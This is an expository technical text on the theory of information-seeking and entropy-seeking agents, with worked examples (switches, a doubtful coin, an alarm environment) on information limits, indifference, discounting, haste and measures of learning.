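An agent can reach this limit. For example, an agent might have 20 unread switches and a faulty reader that has a 1% chance of working on each attempt and otherwise shows a blank. As long as a switch remains unread, each attempt has an expected gain of exactly 0.01 bits. Each switch takes an average of 100 attempts to read, so all 20 take an average of 2,000. The standard deviation is about 445 attempts, so a single run can easily take longer than average.

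A step that gives no information itself may still be worth taking because it leads to information later. Suppose an agent looks H steps ahead and, at some steps, expects its plan to yield at least e bits over the next H steps. Each gain can count toward at most H of these steps, so the expected number of such steps is at most H times the prior entropy divided by e. For H = 10, e = 0.01 and the same 20 bits of prior entropy, the limit rises to 20,000 steps.

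These limits do not restrict when the informative steps occur. If the 20 switches are behind a door that opens only at step one million, the agent learns their settings after that, so its age alone does not determine how much it has left to learn. The informative steps also need not be consecutive, because the agent's uncertainty can rise again after a long period in which it learns little.

The expected numbers come from the agent's own forecast. Under the true environment μ, the general limit is again larger by a factor of 1/w(μ). With 20 switches there are 2²⁰ possible settings, so this limit is about 2 billion steps. In the faulty-reader example, the number of attempts does not depend on how the switches are set, so the true average is still 2,000.

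### Three ways to run out

An agent may have no information left to gain because it has identified its world, because its remaining hypotheses predict the same observations under every policy, or because an earlier choice made the remaining evidence impossible to obtain.

The agent in the three-switch world identifies its world after three readings. If the world also had a fourth switch, sealed inside a wall and connected to nothing, and the agent's class distinguished its two positions, some hypotheses would be impossible to tell apart. The class would contain 16 environments, with 4 bits of prior entropy, but the agent could gain only 3 of those bits. After that, two equally weighted environments would remain, and both assign the same probability to every observation under every policy. The agent would still have 1 bit of uncertainty, but its expected gain would be zero.

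The last bit exists only because the class lists the same rule twice. If the designer merges each such pair into one environment, the prior entropy drops to 3 bits and the agent can remove all its uncertainty. A class that lists computer programs will usually contain many duplicates, because different programs can compute the same environment. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, point out that even with a finite class, there may be no policy that can identify the true world.

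Closed-off evidence is a more serious loss because the remaining worlds really are different. An example by Viteri and colleagues has two hidden bits, and so four possible worlds. The agent's first action reveals whichever bit it chooses, and every later observation is zero, whatever the agent does. If the four worlds start with equal weights, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, resolves 1 bit at the first step and never resolves the other. The two remaining worlds differ in what the other action would have revealed at the start, but the agent cannot go back and try it.

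Viteri and colleagues measure this loss without a prior by asking how accurately someone could use the agent's history to reproduce the result of an experiment the agent could have run from the start. If the agent read the first bit, that person can only guess what reading the second would have shown, and a fair guess is wrong half the time. If the agent reads the first bit with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second. These errors always add up to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more, and no policy is better than another for both bits.

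Planning cannot prevent the loss in this world, because either first action loses one bit. Planning would help if only one action destroyed information. For example, if reading the third switch in the three-switch world jammed the other two, an information-seeking agent with at least three steps left would read that switch last and still learn all 3 bits.

Remaining uncertainty is therefore an upper limit on what the agent can still expect to gain. An agent with no uncertainty has nothing left to gain, but an agent with 1 bit of uncertainty may expect to gain all of it, part of it or none.

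### What the agent has learned in the limit

An information-seeking agent can learn to predict what would happen next under any policy, even if it never identifies its world. Orseau and colleagues proved in 2013 that the agent's forecasts match the true environment in the limit, including those for actions it does not take. In the three-switch world, an agent that has read every switch may wait forever, but it still knows what each reading would show and that the screen shows heads half the time.

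The theorem assumes that a countable class of environments contains the true one and that an optimal policy for gaining information exists. It also places conditions on the prior and the horizon. The horizon matters because an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to cross an empty room to reach a switch, so it might never learn how the switch is set. The theorem describes the limit of an endless life, so it does not apply to an agent that runs out of time at a fixed step.

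For a prior with finite entropy and an agent that counts all future gains equally, a short argument explains the result. Let V be the most information the agent can still expect to gain after history h. The value of any policy is the belief-weighted average of the divergences of the candidate environments from the mixture. This average is at least as large as the term for the true environment μ alone, so for every policy

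w(μ | h) × KL(μ ‖ ξ) ≤ V, and therefore KL(μ ‖ ξ) ≤ V / w(μ | h).

The divergence here covers all future observations under that policy, whether or not the agent ever follows it. Since the total expected gain is finite, V shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the agent follows its optimal policy. Cohen and colleagues proved that the weight w(μ | h) does not shrink to zero, so the divergence must shrink to zero for every policy.

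For example, if V is 0.001 bits and the true environment has a weight of 1/4, the divergence is at most 0.004 bits under any policy. Pinsker's inequality, which uses divergence to bound differences in probability, then implies that the agent's probability for any future event is within 4 percentage points of the true one. The agent can be this accurate with only a quarter of its belief on the true environment because the other environments with substantial weight must make nearly the same predictions.

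Viteri and colleagues note that the theorem covers only what can still happen after the history the agent has reached, not opportunities the agent has already lost. In the four-world example, the agent correctly predicts zeros under every policy after its first step, so the theorem's conclusion holds even though 1 bit remains unresolved.

The theorem also guarantees convergence in each world separately, but it gives no deadline that applies to all of them. In the lamp worlds, the agent can predict everything once the lamp has lit up. But however long the agent has waited in the dark, there are worlds in which the lamp has yet to light up.

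## Does the agent become indifferent?

Over its whole life, a knowledge-seeking agent can expect to gain at most the entropy of its prior, which is finite. As it learns, the information it can still expect to gain shrinks toward zero. This suggests that the agent will eventually have almost no reason to prefer one action to another, and that its behavior will become arbitrary.

The remaining gain shrinks only if the agent keeps collecting information. But even when little gain remains, the agent is not necessarily indifferent.

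### A millionth of a bit

An exact maximizer uses values only to rank policies, and multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, measuring information in nats instead of bits multiplies every value by 0.693 but doesn't change what the agent does. The agent's choice also stays the same if every value shrinks by the same factor, from about 1 bit to about a millionth of a bit.

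The agent can either toss the coin, which is fair or two-headed, or wait. The first toss has an expected gain of 0.311 bits. After ten heads in a row, the expected gain of the next toss is 0.005 bits, and after 24 heads it is 0.0000007 bits. Waiting has an expected gain of zero, so the agent chooses the 25th toss for the same reason it chose the first. If the coin has two heads, no toss ever settles the question, so every further toss has some expected gain and the agent tosses forever.

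Discounting does not make the agent indifferent. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gain 1,000 steps away is weighted at about 0.00004 times the same gain now. If the coin lay 1,000 steps away and nothing closer offered any information, the agent would still make the trip.

In one sense the agent has less at stake, because it now loses at most a millionth of a bit by choosing wrongly. That matters for an agent that also values something other than information, such as the agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, which also seeks reward. A pure knowledge-seeker can only compare a small gain of information with other gains of information, so it still chooses the small gain when the others are smaller.

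### When every action is worth the same

An exact maximizer is indifferent between actions only when their values are equal, and small values can still differ. If the doubtful coin lands tails, the agent knows the coin is fair, and from then on tossing and waiting are both worth exactly 0 bits. The same thing happens in the three-switch world after the third reading. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, so when no action can provide information, every policy is optimal.

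The agent's behavior then depends entirely on its tie-breaking rule. Leike defines an information-seeking agent as one that follows a policy with the highest value, but when several policies share that value, the definition does not specify which to follow. A program that takes the first action on its list would read the first switch over and over. One that picks at random among the five actions would watch the screen one step in five. The designer could also make the agent wait. The agent loses no information under any of these rules.

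Ties can also occur when there is plenty to learn. For AIXI, the reward-seeking agent, Leike constructed an "indifference prior" under which every policy is optimal, provided the agent counts reward over only a fixed number of steps. When the agent has two actions, the prior includes a version of each environment for every possible string of scrambling bits, and a bit of 1 swaps the two actions at that step. All the strings have equal weight, so the agent's forecast is the same whichever action it takes. If the agent's horizon becomes longer while the prior stays the same, the added steps are not scrambled and the result no longer holds.

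The same construction works on an information-seeking agent. Suppose one button lights a red lamp and another lights a blue lamp, but at each of ten steps a hidden fair bit decides whether the buttons are swapped. Pressing either button reveals that step's bit, so each press is worth 1 bit, and every policy that presses a button at each step collects all 10 bits. If the agent can only press one of the two buttons at each step, it is indifferent between them from the first step, when it still has all 10 bits to learn.

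Actions tie at exactly zero expected information gain mostly in small classes like the three-switch world. If the class contains all computable environments, each with a positive weight, then after any finite history and for any next action, some environments fit everything the agent has seen but predict different results. Every action therefore has positive expected gain. Late in life, the agent's choices may depend on tiny differences in weight among very improbable worlds.

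### Planners that are only nearly optimal

An agent that computes values approximately can become indifferent well before its remaining gain reaches zero. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* defines a policy as ε-optimal if, after every history, its value is less than ε below the best attainable value. Since expected information gain is never negative, every policy, including one that does nothing, meets this condition once the best attainable value is below ε.

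Suppose ε is 0.01 bits and the agent is tossing the doubtful coin. After eleven heads in a row, its remaining uncertainty is 0.006 bits, so no policy can fall short of the optimum by 0.01 bits or more. The planner may then stop tossing, although the agent still gives a fair coin a probability of 1 in 2,049 and an exact maximizer would continue.

This matters because near-optimal agents are easier to compute than exact ones. A function is limit computable if a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. Leike and Hutter regard this as the minimum for any ideal model, since an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything harder. They prove that both kinds of knowledge-seeker have limit-computable ε-optimal policies, assuming a finite lifetime. For exactly optimal policies, they only prove that a computer could find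 them with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. They leave open whether a better result is possible, but expect that it is not.

A planner can find a near-optimal action by estimating each action's value closely enough. Finding an exactly optimal action is harder because the planner may have to decide whether two actions are tied or differ by less than its current error, and better estimates alone never prove a tie.

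The ε-optimal standard permits arbitrary behavior late in life but does not require it. The agent's actual behavior depends on the planner's errors. If the errors are random, the agent behaves randomly. If the planner consistently overrates one action, the agent may take that action forever, and an observer could easily mistake this for pursuit of a goal.

One remedy is to measure the planner's error as a fraction of the best attainable value. Suppose the planner must always achieve at least 99 percent of that value, and the discount factor is 0.9. Waiting one step before tossing the coin loses 10 percent, so the planner has to toss immediately, whether it has seen 24 heads or none. But this requires more and more precision, because late in a run of heads each further head roughly halves the expected gain. If the agent computes the weight of the two-headed coin after n heads as 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ)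 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the result is exactly 1 from the 53rd head on. The agent then calculates that another toss would gain it nothing, so tossing and waiting tie, even though the true expected gain is still slightly positive.

Leike and Hutter's agent alternates between seeking information and seeking reward, and its planning error shrinks over time. At step t, the agent seeks information only if more than εₜ bits are available, using a planner whose error is less than εₜ/2. Whenever it seeks information, it therefore gets more than half of what is available. The threshold εₜ must fall to zero, but not too fast. With geometric discounting, 1/√t falls slowly enough, and the threshold is then 0.01 bits after 10,000 steps and 0.001 bits after a million.

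### Putting off learning forever

An agent with an endless life and no discounting has a different reason to be indifferent, because it loses nothing by waiting. At every step in the three-switch world, some optimal plan begins with waiting. If the agent replans at each step and breaks ties in favor of waiting, it never reads a switch. Its total gain is then zero, even though no single wait was a mistake.

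The remaining gain stays at 3 bits throughout, so this kind of indifference is not caused by a lack of things to learn. The agent is indifferent only about timing. Any policy that is certain to eventually read all three switches is optimal, but always waiting has a value of 0 and is not optimal.

In some worlds the agent even has a reason to prefer waiting. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* quotes the slogan "Immortal agents are lazy" and describes an agent that can collect a single reward of (k − 1)/k by acting at step k. The reward is always slightly larger one step later, so an agent that lives forever keeps delaying and never collects it.

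For example, suppose an agent has a device that can read one switch, can be used only once, and works with probability (k − 1)/k at step k. Using it at step k gains the agent an expected (k − 1)/k bits. The agent can get as close to 1 bit as it likes by waiting, but no policy achieves the full bit, so none is optimal. Leike's definitions avoid this problem by using a finite horizon.

Whether the agent ever uses the reader depends on which kind of finite horizon it has. An agent that counts gains up to a fixed step m uses the reader at step m, but a horizon that moves with the agent creates no such deadline. Suppose the agent always counts only the current step and the next one. At step k, it can use the reader now for (k − 1)/k bits or at the next step for k/(k + 1) bits, so it waits. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it never uses the reader.

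*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) gives an example of this with rewards, in which an agent with a two-step moving horizon always delays and never receives a reward. An agent with geometric discounting does not delay forever in the same environment. The paper describes endless delay as the worst behavior that inconsistent discounting can cause, but notes that it seems rare in programs that play strategic games. A fixed lifetime also prevents it if the designer knows in advance how long the agent will live.

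A discount factor below 1 removes the tie in the three-switch world, because every step of waiting makes the same information worth less. It also gives the agent a definite best time to use the reader, which is step 4 with a discount factor of 0.9, step 32 with 0.999, and about step 1,000 with 0.999999. This time grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, which fits a warning in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that discount factors close to 1 lead to the same problems as an infinite horizon without discounting.

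### The alarm environment

Postponing is harmless if the agent eventually gets the same information. Viteri and colleagues constructed an environment where an agent that lives forever can permanently give up a chance to learn something and still receive the maximum total information gain.

A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but not when, and then the machine's display goes dark. Play keeps the display active but does not reveal whether the alarm will ever ring. The display shows digits and colors that follow a known random rule, so it provides no information about the alarm, though it attracts agents that value surprising observations. In both modes, every second observation after startup is an alarm check, which shows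 whether the alarm is ringing at that moment.

The prior gives a probability of 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first check, 1/8 to one that rings at the second, and so on. Whether the alarm ever rings therefore has an entropy of 1 bit. If it does ring, which has a probability of 1/2, its delay has an entropy of 2 bits. The prior entropy is 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 2 bits.

An agent that inspects gains 1 bit at startup. It then expects to gain 1/2 bit from the first alarm check, 1/4 from the second and so on, which adds up to the other bit. An agent that plays gains nothing at startup, but each silent check makes it more confident that the alarm will never ring. If it does ring, the agent learns everything at once. The expected totals, worked out here from the prior, are:

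| Alarm checks so far | Expected total after inspection | Expected total after play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.592 |
| 5 | 1.969 | 1.868 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 1.993 |
| Limit | 2 | 2 |

The gap between the columns is the uncertainty that an agent in play mode still expects to have about whether the alarm will ever ring. It shrinks at exactly the same rate as the uncertainty about the doubtful coin, because an alarm that will ring stays silent at the next check with probability 1/2, the same probability that a fair coin lands heads. In the limit the gap is zero. Over an endless life without discounting, every policy has a total value of 2 bits, so every policy is optimal, including those that skip inspection.

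An agent that skips inspection still gives up some information. Suppose it plays and hears nothing for a million checks. Its history is the same whether the alarm will never ring or will ring at the next check. Any rule for guessing inspection's answer from that history guesses the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. This holds after any finite number of silent checks, since only an infinite record of silence would show that the alarm never rings.

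The total value barely reflects this loss because it is an average over the prior. After ten silent checks, an agent in play mode can guess that the alarm will never ring, and it expects to be wrong about once in 1,000 times. The guess is wrong in every world where the alarm rings at the eleventh check, but these worlds have so little prior weight that they hardly affect the average. Viteri and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a finite class where every world has positive weight. The weights in such a class have a fixed minimum, so if the average error shrinks to zero, the error in every world must too.

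A fixed finite horizon or any discount factor below 1 restores the preference for inspection. Inspection has the higher undiscounted total after any number of steps, so the agent prefers it at any finite horizon. Viteri and colleagues rewrite the discounted total as a weighted average of these undiscounted totals, so inspection has the higher discounted total too.

With a discount factor of 0.9, inspection is worth 1.68 bits and play is worth 1.27. Inspection's advantage shrinks to about 0.05 bits at 0.99 and 0.006 bits at 0.999, but an exact maximizer inspects in all three cases. It becomes indifferent only when the discount factor is exactly 1, so its behavior changes abruptly there even though the values change smoothly. A planner with an error of 0.01 bits could skip inspection at 0.999.

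A designer could also avoid the tie by measuring learning differently. Viteri and colleagues study one alternative, which adds up the absolute changes in the agent's weights. Under this measure, inspection scores 2 and play about 1.63 over an endless life without discounting. But these scores do not telescope, so the agent can earn more by learning in smaller steps. In another environment, the agent can learn four hidden bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never find out the fourth. The absolute measure gives 1.875 for all four bits and 3 for the three, so an agent that maximizes it chooses to learn less. An agent that maximizes expected information gain chooses all four, because they give 4 bits instead of 3.

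## Does the agent hurry to learn early?

An information-seeking agent's value is linear in bits, so the last bit it can learn counts for as much as the first. A limited supply of information therefore gives it no reason to hurry or to make the supply last, as a person might. It would hurry only because of a discount factor, a danger, a deadline, or evidence that may disappear.

### A limited supply does not cause haste

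Without discounting, the agent's expected total gain depends only on how much uncertainty it expects to have left at the end, not on when or in what order the gains occur. In the three-switch world, it can read the switches in any order and still gain 3 bits.

Sun and colleagues prove a related result for an agent with a fixed life span. At any point in its life, the plan that maximizes the information it can still expect to gain also maximizes its expected lifetime gain, because what it has already learned is the same under every plan. The agent therefore ranks its options by the information it can still gain from them, however close it is to the limit.

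A constant discount factor γ reduces the value of a gain by the same proportion for each step of delay, whatever the gain's size. The agent prefers c bits after k steps to b bits now if c × γᵏ is greater than b, so only the ratio of c to b and the length of the delay matter. With γ = 0.9, the agent turns down 1 bit now for 1.2 bits at the next step, which count as 1.08, but not for 1.1 bits, which count as 0.99. It makes the same choices when the amounts are a thousand times smaller.

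*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, and derives one rule for all of them. An agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and act when the two rates are equal. (A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 10.5 percent per step.) An unread switch holds 1 bit however long the agent leaves it, so the reward for reading it does not grow. An agent that discounts at all will therefore read it immediately.

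One of their examples, the owner of a non-renewable resource, also has a finite supply. The owner earns the price minus the extraction cost on each unit. If this margin grows faster than the discount rate, the owner leaves the resource in the ground, and if it grows more slowly, the owner sells everything now. Scarcity affects the decision through the market, because the price would collapse if all owners sold at once. In equilibrium, the margin therefore rises at exactly the discount rate. An information-seeking agent has no market for its bits, so they don't become more valuable as fewer remain.

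The agent may have a reason to wait if a source of information grows. Suppose a recorder stores one new hidden bit at every step, and the agent can read it only once. Reading it after k steps is worth k × γᵏ. For γ = 0.99, this value is highest at 99 and 100 steps. If the recorder has room for only 50 bits, the agent reads it after 50 steps. The limit makes the agent act sooner only because waiting longer would add no more information.

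### Discounting as a penalty on uncertainty

A short calculation shows exactly what a discounting agent tries to achieve. Let H₀ be its starting entropy and Hₜ the entropy it expects to have after t steps. The first gain has full weight, the second has weight γ, and so on, so the value of a policy is

V = (H₀ − H₁) + γ(H₁ − H₂) + γ²(H₂ − H₃) + …

Without discounting, the entropies between the first and the last would cancel. With discounting, each later entropy Hₜ appears once with weight −γᵗ⁻¹ and once with weight +γᵗ, which leaves −(1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹. Collecting these terms gives

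V = H₀ − (1 − γ)(H₁ + γH₂ + γ²H₃ + …).

The starting entropy is the same for every policy, so the agent maximizes its value by minimizing the discounted sum of later entropies. It tries to spend little time uncertain, and uncertainty in the near future counts the most. The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the formula subtracts a weighted average of the agent's future uncertainty.

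In the three-switch world with γ = 0.9, an agent that reads the switches immediately has 2 bits of uncertainty after the first step, 1 bit after the second and none afterwards. Its value is 3 − 0.1 × (2 + 0.9 × 1) = 2.71 bits, which matches the direct sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81. For an agent that waits ten steps first, discounting multiplies each gain by a further 0.9¹⁰, and the value falls to 0.94 bits. Both agents eventually know all three switches, so the waiting agent's value is 1.77 bits lower only because it stayed uncertain for ten more steps.

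Discounting also affects the order in which the agent learns. Suppose one panel shows 4 bits, another shows 1 bit, and the agent can look at one panel per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, starting with the 4-bit panel is worth 4 + 0.9 = 4.9 bits, and starting with the 1-bit panel is worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 bits.

### Danger, deadlines and vanishing evidence

A risk of destruction has the same effect as a discount factor. Sun and colleagues interpret discounting as a probability of 1 − γ, at each step, that the agent has to leave its environment. An agent that does not discount but has a 10 percent chance of destruction after every step therefore expects to gain 2.71 bits if it reads the three switches immediately and 0.94 bits if it waits ten steps first. Under this interpretation, the average that the agent subtracts in the formula for V is the uncertainty it expects to have when its life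 ends.

The effective discount factor is the agent's discount factor multiplied by its probability of surviving each step. A discount factor of 0.99 and a 2 percent risk of destruction per step give an effective discount factor of about 0.97.

If the agent does not know how dangerous its world is, it may hurry less the longer it survives. Tannira and Bettencourt average over many possible hazard rates and find that the effective discount rate falls with delay. In one version of their formula, with an average hazard of 10 percent, the rate is 5 percent after 10 steps and about 0.9 percent after 100. An agent that has survived for 100 steps is probably in one of the safer worlds.

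Unlike a discount factor, a danger may be reducible by the agent. Suppose the agent can spend one step building a shelter that ends the 10 percent risk from then on. With three unread switches, building first yields an expected 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 bits, slightly less than the 2.71 bits from reading immediately. With four switches, building first yields 3.6 bits and reading immediately yields 3.44. The shelter is worth building for four switches because reading them takes longer. If a single look revealed all four, the agent would look first and gain 4 bits.

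A deadline limits how late the agent can learn but does not by itself give it a reason to learn early. Without discounting, the agent in the three-switch world can wait until only three steps remain, because it knows exactly how long the readings take. An agent that can only toss the doubtful coin loses information by waiting, because another toss always teaches it something on average. With ten steps left, it loses about 0.005 bits by wasting one.

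The foragers simulated by Barendregt and colleagues also have a deadline, because their number of steps is fixed. When conditions become stable enough and feedback reliable enough, both the reward-seeking and the information-seeking forager stop sampling and commit to an option at every step. In the simulations, the number of steps did not noticeably affect the point at which this happened.

The agent has a reason to inspect evidence early if that evidence may vanish. Suppose a chalk mark holds 1 bit and has a 50 percent chance of disappearing at each step, while a logbook holds 4 bits and has a 10 percent chance of disappearing. An undiscounted agent that can inspect one per step expects 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 bits if it starts with the chalk mark and 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 bits if it starts with the logbook. It starts with the chalk mark because delaying that inspection by a step loses an expected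 0.5 bits, compared with 0.4 bits for the logbook. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals become 4.24 and 4.45, so the agent starts with the logbook.

An observer therefore cannot tell from an agent's hurry how much it discounts. Tannira and Bettencourt make this point about people and animals, whose measured impatience reflects both their discounting and how they expect rewards to change. Someone may seem more impatient for food than for money, even with the same discount rate for both, because food perishes.

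### The quick method and the careful method

Haste can make an agent give up information permanently. Suppose the agent in the three-switch world must choose between two methods. The quick one immediately reveals two switches and destroys the third. The careful one reveals all three together after n steps of preparation.

The quick method is worth 2 bits and the careful one 3γⁿ. Without discounting, the agent always chooses the careful method if it has enough time. With γ = 0.99, the careful method is worth 2.007 bits for n = 40 and 1.987 bits for n = 41, so the agent chooses the quick method from n = 41 on. Other discount factors give other limits:

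| Discount factor | Shortest preparation for which the quick method wins |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 steps |
| 0.99 | 41 steps |
| 0.999 | 406 steps |
| 0.9999 | 4,055 steps |

The formula for V describes the same choice in terms of uncertainty. The quick method leaves the agent with 1 bit of uncertainty forever, while the careful one leaves it with 3 bits for n steps and none afterwards. If n is large enough, the discounting agent would rather never know the third switch than go so long without knowing any of them.

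The limit of 41 steps does not depend on how much there is to learn. It is the same for a choice between 200 and 300 switches as for one between 0.002 and 0.003 bits. With an added 1 percent risk of destruction at each step, however, the quick method is better from n = 21.

For any fixed preparation time, the agent chooses the careful method if its discount factor is close enough to 1. For a preparation time of 1,000 steps, a discount factor of 0.9996 is high enough. The comparison counts only lost information, so it leaves out any other harm from a hasty experiment.

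### Learning as an investment

A reward-seeking agent has a reason to learn early, because it can use what it learns for the rest of its life. An information-seeking agent lacks this reason. Tannira and Bettencourt describe exploration as an investment. Their agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The safe arm always pays the same amount. The risky arm always pays 1 if it is good and always pays 0 if it is bad, so one pull reveals which it is.

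Suppose the safe arm gives a reward of 0.5, and the risky arm has a 0.2 probability of being good, in which case it always gives 1. Otherwise it always gives 0. Trying the risky arm once lowers the agent's expected reward on that pull by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the arm is good, the agent can get 0.5 more than the safe arm gives on every later pull, so the information raises its expected reward by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per later pull.

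Without discounting, the exploratory pull is worthwhile if the agent has more than three pulls left after it, and each step of delay forfeits a gain of 0.1. If the agent has only three pulls left in total, it has no reason to explore. The information-seeking agent values the same pull at 0.722 bits whether it has a thousand pulls left or one.

Discounting also affects the two agents differently. For the reward-seeking agent, the discounted later benefits of trying the risky arm add up to 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ), so it tries the arm only if its discount factor γ is above 0.75. A less patient one never learns the arm's reward. The information-seeking agent values the information itself, so impatience gives it a reason to pull the risky arm immediately.

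Barendregt and colleagues saw a similar difference in their simulations. When the foragers ignored the future completely, the reward-seeking forager stopped sampling and only made commitments, while the information-seeking one kept doing both.

### Looking ahead without a fixed end

An agent with no fixed end to its life can compare plans only if their values are finite. For a source such as an unknown Gaussian mean, the undiscounted total information gain is infinite. An agent that observes at every step stays about half a bit ahead of one that observes at every second step, but both totals are infinite, so the agent cannot rank the faster plan above the slower one. If the supply of information is finite, both plans have the same finite total.

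Sun and colleagues conclude that if the agent lives forever, the total information content of the environment, or the speed at which it grows, must be bounded. Under a fixed policy, looking τ + 1 steps ahead instead of τ increases the value by the expected information gain from the extra step, multiplied by γ^τ. If that gain never exceeds some fixed amount G, these increases shrink fast enough for the value to converge, even if the environment never runs out of information. Sun and colleagues prove that this holds for an agent that learns the transition probabilities of a world with finitely many states and actions, starting from a standard kind of prior.

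A planner that looks only τ steps ahead misses at most G × γ^τ/(1 − γ) bits. With G = 1, γ = 0.99 and τ = 500, this is 0.66 bits. If the supply of information is finite, the agent also cannot gain more after step τ than its remaining uncertainty. With 3 bits of uncertainty, it misses at most 3 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.02 bits. So an agent with little left to learn can plan fewer steps ahead and still lose almost nothing.

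### Measures of learning that favor slowness

An agent that maximizes expected information gain never benefits from splitting the same information into smaller pieces. Viteri and colleagues compare four measures in an environment with four hidden bits and sixteen equally likely worlds. There, the absolute measure, which adds up the absolute changes in the agent's weights, gives a higher score to learning three of the bits one at a time than to learning all four at once.

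Besides information gain and the absolute measure, they consider two other measures of how far the agent's beliefs move at each step. The Brier measure adds up the squared changes in the weights, and the Hellinger measure adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the weights. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Measure | Four bits at once | Three bits one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
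| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 |

The Hellinger measure also favors the three slow bits. Under this measure and the absolute one, a single step can score at most 2, however much the agent learns from it. Under the absolute measure, a step that halves the number of possibilities scores 1, because half the weight moves from the eliminated worlds to the others. Two bits learned in separate steps therefore score 2, more than the 1.875 for four bits learned at once.

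Enough discounting reverses the preference, because later bits count for less. The agent chooses all four bits if its discount factor is below about 0.85 under the Hellinger measure or about 0.56 under the absolute measure. Viteri and colleagues also show that the Hellinger measure, like the absolute one, favors inspection in the alarm environment, so the preference for slowness depends on the choices available.

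The absolute measure also has no finite limit, even when the prior entropy is finite. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. A decisive test would score 1. The agent could instead run a series of weak tests, each equally likely to raise or lower its probability for the first hypothesis by 0.1, until that probability reaches 0 or 1. This takes 25 tests on average, and each scores 0.2, for an average total of 5. With moves of 0.01, the average total is 50. In every case the agent learns exactly 1 bit, but under the absolute measure it also scores when evidence returns it to an earlier belief.

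The Hellinger measure does have a limit, because its expected total is never more than 0.69 times the expected information gain in bits. It also favors slowness less consistently. Learning four bits one at a time scores 2.34, compared with 1.5 for learning them all at once, but learning a single bit scores 0.59 with one decisive test and only about 0.35 with a long series of very weak ones.

The Brier measure telescopes like entropy, so the agent cannot raise its undiscounted total by learning more slowly. But the measure is not linear in bits. When the agent learns the four bits one by one, the first is worth 1/16, the second 1/8, the third 1/4 and the fourth 1/2, which is eight times as much as the first.

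Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give a general condition for avoiding a preference for learning slowly. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news to someone facing some decision. They prove that valid measures are the only payment schemes that never reward someone for delaying the release of information. No distance between beliefs is valid, which rules out the absolute measure. That result does not cover the Hellinger measure, which is the square of a distance, but the Hellinger measure is not valid either, because it scores the same four bits higher when they arrive one by one. KL-divergence is valid, because it equals the value of news to a forecaster who is paid the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth.

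## Does the agent drift toward noise?

In a world with randomness, an agent that has learned everything still receives observations it cannot predict. An entropy-seeking agent values these observations, so it spends its late life on the noisiest source it can find. An information-seeking agent gives pure noise a value of zero and is drawn to it only if its class of environments, or its way of estimating information, treats noise as something to learn.

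### Information plus noise

The entropy-seeking agent scores an observation e by −log₂ ξ(e), where ξ is its mixture. For any environment ν, this score is the sum of two terms:

−log₂ ξ(e) = log₂ (ν(e) / ξ(e)) + (−log₂ ν(e)).

Averaged over the observations that ν produces, the first term becomes the KL-divergence of ν from the mixture and the second becomes the entropy of ν's own forecast. Averaging again over all environments, weighted by the agent's beliefs, gives

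Ent(ξ) = Σ w(ν) KL(ν ‖ ξ) + Σ w(ν) Ent(ν).

The first sum is the expected information gain. The second is noise, the unpredictability that would remain on average for someone who knew the environment.

Over a whole life, the first sum totals at most the prior entropy, while the second has no such limit. Watching the screen in the three-switch world for 1,000 steps is worth 1,000 bits to an entropy-seeking agent, although the world contains only 3 bits of information. As the agent learns, the first sum shrinks for every action, and the ranking of actions comes to depend on the second. If no action can yield more than 0.01 bits of information, an entropy-seeking agent that looks one step ahead always prefers an action with 0.02 bits more noise than the others.

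### Switches and the screen

An unread fair switch and the screen are both worth 1 bit per step to the entropy-seeking agent. If it counts 1,000 steps equally, it can collect the maximum of 1,000 bits by watching the screen at every step, or by reading each switch once and watching the screen the rest of the time. It has no reason to prefer the second plan, so it may never learn how the switches are set.

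The tie becomes a preference for noise if the agent believes that a switch is 90 percent likely to be up. Reading the switch is then worth 0.47 bits of information, while the screen is still worth 1 bit, all of it noise. Reading uses a step that the agent could spend at the screen and leads to nothing better later, so the agent never reads this switch, whatever its discount factor or horizon. The information-seeking agent values reading the switch at 0.47 bits and the screen at zero.

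An entropy-seeking agent prefers noise only when noise yields more bits per step than the remaining information. If one look revealed all three fair switches, a discounting agent would look first, for 3 bits, and then turn to the screen. Such an agent may therefore explore well early in its life.

The doubtful coin, which is either fair or two-headed, shows the change happening gradually. Suppose the screen's flips land heads only 11 percent of the time, so that each is worth 0.5 bits. To an entropy-seeking agent that looks one step ahead, the first toss of the coin is worth 0.811 bits. After one head the next toss is worth 0.650 bits, and after two heads it is worth 0.469, so the agent switches to the screen with 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the coin remaining. An agent that looks far ahead would keep tossing to find out whether the coin is a better source of noise than the screen, since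 a fair coin would supply 1 bit per toss from then on.

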